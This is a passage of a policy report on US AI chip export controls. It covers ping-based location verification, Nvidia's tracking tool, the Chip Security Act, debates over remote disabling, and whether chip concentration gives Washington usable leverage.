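4. The server measures how long the exchange took and works out how far away the chip could possibly be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

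A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 km of that server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal through optical fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back, and software can't shorten that time.

A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen. It could also be a short drive from the server, on a network that is congested or sends traffic by a roundabout route. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the distance. The true distance is usually well below that limit, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay.

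Using more servers narrows the area where a chip could be, because the chip has to be within the permitted distance of each one. Some places are still hard to rule out. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. Ordinary network delays could easily make the reply take longer than that.

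Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that resolution, an official often could not tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

### CSET's study of the alternatives

In October 2026 CSET published the most thorough comparison of ways to check where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) is an interview about the results with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the co-authors. The comparison covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. The geolocation methods are satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the signal-delay method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

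CSET judged each method of locating chips by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay measurements met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated how many diverted chips each method would find in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, but it does not show how much smuggling either would catch. The researchers still favour inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

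Signal-delay checks need little equipment. CSET's design uses between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which is critical of the idea. The earlier IAPS paper put the set-up cost below $1 million, roughly what an eight-chip H200 server now sells for in China.

The harder part is securely verifying the chips' identities. CSET considered doing this in ordinary software, in firmware (the built-in code that runs a chip) or in hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware is the most secure, but it can't be added to chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, though the R Street Institute notes that some controlled chips lack the protected area that firmware verification would need.

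The location checks would be most useful for detecting a chip that leaves Malaysia and later responds from somewhere too far from its approved site. They would also flag a chip that stopped responding, although it might just be broken or offline. They would not show who was using a chip. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A sophisticated smuggler might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

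Location checks could help a small agency decide where to send its inspectors. Feldgoise says they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. They would do very little about chips already smuggled into China, because the owners have no reason to install the required firmware.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia already has optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health and inventory of their equipment.

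On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. It lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to operators that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, so it cannot check H100s or H200s this way.

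Like the November rule, the requirement will mainly influence companies that want more chips, since Nvidia can enforce it only by refusing future sales.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

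*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose checks that estimate a chip's location from signal delay, or it could accept on-site audits instead.

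Rehman's main criticism is that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or short-notice. An operator who knew the date could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait.

The bill would do little about chips already in foreign data centres, since its requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands. Rapid growth in capacity abroad would partly offset this. If the bill became law in December 2026 and Commerce took the full year allowed, the first protected chips would ship by December 2027. If capacity abroad keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips delivered after that date would account for about 62% of it a year later and 85% after two years.

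Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026) offered a House amendment that would begin with an official assessment of possible mechanisms. By July the Senate's version of the defence bill was due to include the Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Act was still not law at the end of November, and negotiators were expected to publish the defence bill's final text in December.

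Companies disagree with lawmakers about whether the requirement is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him tracking was feasible, though he has nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Since Nvidia now plans to require its own location tool, the strongest remaining objections concern security and cost more than feasibility.

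### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong place, but it does not stop the chip from working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limits on the number of operations a chip can perform, and "offline licensing", under which a chip works only while it has a valid permit.

In one design, each chip has an allowance that falls as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the owner needs a new one, signed with a key that only the licensing authority holds. The authority can stop a chip by declining to renew its allowance, without sending a shutdown signal or knowing where the chip is. If each allowance lasted a month, a diverted chip would stop within a month.

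Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 possible hardware mechanisms, including a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The main difficulty is therefore making the mechanism withstand an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time, not finding space for it on the chip. Adapting the performance counters in existing chips would be cheaper but less secure, because engineers designed those counters to find faults. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, under which inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. That might work under a treaty, but not for chips smuggled into China, where American inspectors could not examine them.

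Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started now, it would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Deployment could be faster if every new chip had the mechanism, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. But companies cannot add it to hardware they have already sold.

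### The dispute over remote disabling

The case for built-in disabling is that it would make licence conditions enforceable. The government now has to decide before delivery whether to trust a buyer for the life of the chips. With renewable permits, it could approve a sale to a Gulf company and withdraw permission later if the company broke its promises, so it might approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want such controls to make dangerous training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal.

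In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer argued against building kill switches into chips, saying they would give hackers a dangerous way into the world's computers. The concern is serious, because anyone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to disable chips in hospitals, banks and power companies all at once. The R Street Institute makes a similar argument about location checks. Adding a communication path into the most protected part of a chip, it argues, could undermine the security that part is meant to provide, and attackers could also target the landmark servers.

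Supporters of the Chip Security Act say these fears do not apply to their bill. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). Commerce could not use the bill to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit a company from building one.

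Foreign buyers may not be reassured by that distinction. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls inside chips would damage trust in American technology, and China's response to the H20 suggests that even discussing such controls can damage it. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but within weeks Chinese authorities were reportedly discouraging companies from buying them.

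The episode is weaker evidence about lost sales than it first appears. China produced no public proof of a backdoor, and it also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it wanted customers for its own chipmakers. Its later limits on H200 imports fit that explanation. Buyers in the Gulf or Europe have no comparable domestic supplier to protect, and for now few could get enough chips elsewhere. Nvidia would probably lose fewer sales to a mandatory off-switch in the next year or two than it fears.

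The risk is greater over the six to eight years that development and deployment could take. By then Huawei may have chips to export, and a government choosing a supplier would have to weigh Nvidia's better performance against the possibility that Washington could shut down its data centres. The buying government could not easily check an assurance that a chip had no shutdown function, because nobody can inspect 80 billion transistors one by one.

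## Does concentration give Washington usable leverage?

The US government has leverage over AI if it can change what another government or a company does by withholding computing capacity, or by threatening to. The argument that it has such leverage starts from its large share of the world's chips, but it needs five premises:

1. Most AI capacity is within US reach.
2. The government can act on that capacity, in law and in practice.
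3. Those it cuts off cannot replace the capacity in time.
4. The cost to the United States is bearable.
5. Withholding capacity achieves the aim.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). How fully each premise must hold also depends on the aim. Delaying a rival by a few months requires much less than stopping large training runs everywhere.

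### Weaponised interdependence

The theory behind the argument comes from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks of money, information and goods tend to centralise. For example, a bank gains most from the messaging system that other banks already use, so nearly all banks use the same one. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against others by collecting the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting them off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage.

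A state also needs agencies and laws that let it give orders to the hub. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could collect a huge amount of information from its internet companies, but no US institution could make them cut other countries off. The position with AI chips abroad is nearly the reverse, since Washington can refuse new chips to almost anyone but knows little about what foreign-run data centres do with the chips they have.

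Farrell and Newman also explain how this power can erode. States and companies stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each use of the hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, Beijing seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Rivals can leave slowly by building their own systems. Farrell and Newman expect American power to erode fastest if allies decide that Washington is abusing it, because allies control other important hubs or could set up credible alternatives.

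### Whether the capacity is within reach

The first premise is the best supported. About 90% of the world's AI capacity is on US soil, has an American operator or depends on American chips.

However, 72 of those 90 percentage points are in the United States, mostly in the hands of American companies. Threatening Meta's servers in Texas gives Washington little influence over Abu Dhabi. Foreign buyers want new chips, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The chipmaking hub that matters most for leverage is therefore on another government's territory.

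Washington's leverage over AI chips made abroad comes mainly from the foreign direct product rule, which gives it legal authority over them. Computing capacity in the United States also gives it some leverage, because foreigners rent that capacity and use the models that run on it. The June 2026 model directive cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in one evening. Concentration therefore does give Washington usable leverage, but its leverage over new chips depends on Taiwan's cooperation.

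### Whether the government can act

Washington has broad legal powers over exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use them quickly. However, BIS has far fewer resources than its responsibilities require. Its budget was about $190 million in 2024, while the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case alone were worth about thirteen times that amount. In early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

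The concentration of the industry partly makes up for BIS's small number of inspectors. BIS does not need an inspector in every data centre if it can rely on Nvidia, a few server makers and five hyperscalers, which all have a lot to lose. In November, Nvidia ordered its partners to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. That order probably did more to enforce export controls in a few days than a small inspectorate could do in a year.

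But an agency that relies on a few large companies is also exposed to pressure from them. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang spent years cultivating governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing, with an eye to continuing sales to China. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling Nvidia's chips, shows how such contacts can complicate a case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays the New York Times's account:

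- In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission for the contact.
- The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book.
- The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and it now has a criminal inquiry of its own.

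The Justice Department made the request to pause the investigation, so this sequence does not prove that Nvidia got it stopped, though some officials thought the contact could taint the case. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce reportedly delayed putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The listing came on 23 November 2026, after the scandal over Huang had broken and about fifteen months after the lawyer's email. At 2.6-fold yearly growth, the world's AI capacity more than triples in fifteen months.

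Washington's frequent policy reversals weaken the premise further. Since the start of 2025, it has issued a worldwide licensing rule and declined to enforce it, restricted sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them, approved sales of the H200, and drafted and withdrawn a second worldwide rule. A buyer who expects the policy to change within months has good reason to wait instead of making concessions. CEPA sees a lasting split between Congress, which still believes it can deny China the technology, and the White House, which assumes it can only shape China's rise.

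Supporters of controls can fairly answer that none of these reversals removed the government's power, and that the November 2026 remote-access rule broadened it. Whether BIS can enforce that rule is still uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. The second premise is therefore strong for a single order to a large American company, but much weaker for years of consistent enforcement against small traders abroad.

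### Whether others can replace the capacity

In the short run, nobody can replace American chips on a large scale. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and countries outside China have even fewer alternatives. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies, so Washington can tighten the controls if it decides the race is serious.

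Washington's leverage is more doubtful in the long run. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China's several hundred older lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Chinese factories also get better with practice. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) cites a report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its Ascend line from 20% to 40% in about a year, which doubles output from the same machines.

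However, a processor die needs high-bandwidth memory to become an AI chip, and China still lacks that memory. An estimate of millions of dies is therefore compatible with Huawei's small output. The third premise also depends heavily on keeping foreign memory out of China, and the first attempt to do so went badly. Rhodium Group notes that the press reported the planned memory controls six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei ample time to build a stockpile.

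Critiques such as The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concede that the controls bought time, but argue that they also pushed China to build an independent industry. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* identifies timelines as the central disagreement, which seems right. Someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come before 2030 can accept nearly everything the critics say about Chinese self-reliance and still favour strict controls. The risk of creating a competitor that Washington cannot influence at all should worry people much more if they expect AI to develop over several decades.

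China's trade figures suggest that independence from foreign chip suppliers takes a long time. Its chip output has almost quadrupled in ten years, according to ISI Markets, but its chip imports have grown at roughly the same rate.

### What it costs the United States

#### Lost sales

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that American chipmakers need global sales to pay for their next generation of products, so blocking exports eventually weakens the companies that give Washington its power. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company reported a $5.5 billion charge, about 4% of its $130 billion revenue in the preceding financial year.

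The loss is small while demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell the same factory output to someone else, but it would grow if supply caught up. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a much harsher case, in which controls gradually spread to all semiconductors and American firms lose all their Chinese revenue. The result is a useful warning about controls on ordinary chips, but it applies poorly to AI chips because it assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so companies in Taiwan, South Korea or Europe can take over the lost sales. The rule already applies to most of those companies for advanced AI chips.

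#### Retaliation

China can also withhold supplies that chipmakers need. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) states that China has about 90% of the rare earths required for chip production and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. Even a small share matters because a factory can stop if it runs out of one cheap material. *Chained to China* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025) warns of a similar dependence on China for the older, simpler chips that nearly every electronic device contains. It forecasts a surge in Chinese production that could drive other makers out of business, and says such vulnerabilities can take years to undo.

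The best evidence that this threat works is that Washington suspended its 2025 extension of export controls after China restricted rare earths. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation is one reason Washington will probably not commit fully to strict enforcement.

China's leverage from rare earths can erode, though, just as Washington's leverage from chips can. After China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. Mines and refineries are slow to build, but they are probably easier to replicate than TSMC's factories. China's counter-leverage may therefore be strong this decade and weaker in the next, much like Washington's.

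#### Which side is more exposed

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and used the tables to model a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

The tables matter because most industries use chips that someone else has already built into a component. Suppose chips make up 10% of the cost of a car radio, and radios make up 2% of the cost of a car. The car then depends on chips for

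0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%

of its cost through the radio alone. Adding up the brakes, the engine controls and every other such path gives the car industry's full dependence. China makes a large share of the world's electronics and other manufactured goods, so it is unsurprising that a chip shortage would do more damage there.

A war over Taiwan would also shrink China's economy more than that of the United States, according to estimates in Insurance Journal (2026). In the first year, China's GDP would fall by 11% and US GDP by 6.6%, a ratio of about 1.7. These estimates include the effects of war damage and other disruption as well as lost chips.

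Neither figure shows who would give way first. A government that controls the press and faces no elections may tolerate larger losses than an elected one. The 2.7 figure also covers the whole economy. A shock in Taiwan could hurt the US AI industry more than China's, because American AI companies depend on TSMC's newest processors and US controls already keep most of those from China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that fighting over Taiwan would endanger American AI companies' prospects.

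The war estimates are worse for some countries whose help Washington needs than for China. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%. Both have good reason to object to any US policy that makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely.

#### Allied vetoes and distrust

Four other governments can obstruct a US policy of withholding chips by refusing to restrict their own companies or, in an extreme case, by refusing to supply American companies.

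| Government | What Washington needs from it | Limits to its cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's processors and packaging, and checks on who orders them | Calls moving 40% of chip capacity to the United States "impossible" |
| Netherlands | Limits on ASML's sales and servicing in China | By early 2025 restricted parts and upgrades, but not servicing |
| Japan | Limits on its toolmakers, and materials for chip factories | Same position on servicing as the Netherlands |
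| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for American chips, and none for Chinese ones | Lost a large Chinese market when the United States restricted memory sales |

Servicing shows how much one refusal can matter. In October 2022 American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese firms had to withdraw only those with US passports. The foreign firms argue that if they left, Chinese engineers they had trained would replace them, and they could no longer see what the factories are doing. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this second argument is that using the chokepoint (withholding service) would destroy the panopticon (the view inside the factories).

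Washington can try to override such refusals. Under a December 2024 rule, it claims authority over certain chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain a single American chip. The proposed MATCH Act would put further pressure on ASML and Tokyo Electron, and Fedasiuk and Torres want restrictions on servicing China's existing machines. An allied government could still tell its companies to disobey, and Washington's threats are weaker against more valuable allies because it could hardly punish ASML or TSMC severely without hurting American chip production.

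During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Mastanduno (2025) finds that tensions and jealousies disrupted this coordination even though conditions then favoured cooperation more than they do now, and expects such conflicts to recur. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that only a coalition can match China's industrial scale.

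The fourth premise is therefore sound for narrow controls that allies broadly accept. It becomes doubtful when Washington uses its power against those allies, because the controls on China depend on their cooperation.

### Whether withholding capacity achieves the aim

Even a complete cut-off helps only if the target needs large amounts of computing power to do what Washington wants to prevent, and more efficient training reduces that need. On 13 January 2025 the United States published its plan to control AI chips worldwide. A week later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which had reasoning abilities similar to those of OpenAI's o1, and sold access to it for roughly 4% of o1's price.

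The standard reply is that developers with more chips can use the same techniques and get further with them. DeepSeek itself has called its limited access to chips a significant obstacle. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the American advantage in computing capacity would matter more over time. By late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The headline also cites China's chips and a crackdown on distillation, so export controls would not be the only cause of such a lag.

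A simple calculation gives an idea of how much delay a larger gap in capacity can buy. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would double the US lead over China in 2027, from 6 times as much computing capacity to 12 times. Suppose that new chips and better methods together multiply China's effective training capacity by *g* each year. The extra delay, in years, is then the time China needs to make up a doubling:

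log(12 ÷ 6) ÷ log(*g*)

If *g* is 4, the delay is half a year. If AI speeds up research so much that *g* rises to 10, the delay falls to less than four months, although each month would then matter more. These values of *g* are illustrative, and the formula assumes that China uses a constant share of its chips for training and cannot copy American models. Strict controls could plausibly delay Chinese developers by several months, but a delay of several years would require a far larger gap.

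Export controls are a poor way to stop a government or criminal group from misusing an open-weight model that it has already downloaded. Withholding chips does not delete its copy. Forty H200s can hold a copy of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and smaller models run on much less.

Export controls do limit how widely someone can use an AI model. Running a hundred thousand copies of Kimi K3, at forty H200s each, would take four million chips, about as much computing capacity as all of China has. Controls therefore affect a country that wants millions of AI agents working across its economy more than one that wants a few copies for its intelligence service.

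### Three aims compared

The five premises carry different weight for each of the three main uses that people propose for US leverage.

| Aim | What it requires | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing a rival | Steady enforcement and allied help for as long as the delay is useful | Replacement (3) in the long run, enforcement (2) until then |
| Winning concessions from a partner | A believable threat and a believable promise | Action (2), because policy keeps changing |
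| Halting large training runs worldwide | All five premises, in every country that could train a large model | Action (2) and achieving the aim (5) |

#### Slowing a rival

This aim requires the fewest optimistic assumptions. The controls can succeed without stopping China's AI development, since a delay of several months may be worth having. Supporters value the delay most if they expect "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, to turn a small lead into a decisive one. If progress is gradual, the delay is worth less, and the drawbacks of Chinese self-reliance and retaliation matter more.

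Rhodium Group thinks the US must close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rentals before it can have a coherent policy. The case for slowing China therefore depends more on whether Washington enforces its existing rules than on new ones.

#### Winning concessions from a partner

Washington has already used chips successfully as leverage. The United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology and promised large investments in American data centres in return for access to chips. Threatening to refuse chips also does Washington the least harm when it doesn't have to follow through.

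How much a partner will concede depends on how far the concession changes its chances of getting chips:

largest worthwhile concession = value of the chips × (chance of getting them after conceding − chance of getting them anyway)

Repeated policy reversals weaken Washington's leverage because they make both its promise to allow chip sales and its threat to block them less credible. If a buyer values a chip order at $10 billion and expects a 90% chance of receiving it with an agreement and a 10% chance without one, it should be willing to give up as much as $8 billion for the agreement. If reversals change those chances to 70% and 40%, that amount falls to $3 billion.

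Partners have leverage too. The UAE won much easier terms in July 2026, partly because Washington wanted its help with Iran. Washington planned to demand investment from close allies but dropped the plan within weeks. Washington's control over chips gives it the most leverage over a country that badly wants them, has few alternatives and offers little that Washington needs.

#### Halting large training runs worldwide

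A worldwide halt would have to begin in the United States, which has most of the capacity but no law providing for a halt. It would then need to cover American-run and foreign-run data centres abroad, and finally China. Even if Washington could stop every chip within its reach, about 10% of the world's capacity would still be running. Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within weeks. The limit on computing would also have to fall each year as training became more efficient, which would bring more small clusters within its scope.

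Export controls could still support a slower pace. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe full recursive self-improvement may be powerful and dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of frontier development. On that view, the United States can safely slow its own companies only if China slows down too. A larger lead would give American developers a few more months for safety work, but it would not make Chinese developers spend any extra time on safety.

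An actual halt would need China's agreement. Beijing might have some reason to agree, because the side that is behind benefits when the leader stops. But it would want proof that American companies had stopped, and Washington would want the same proof about Chinese sites that it can now observe only by satellite.
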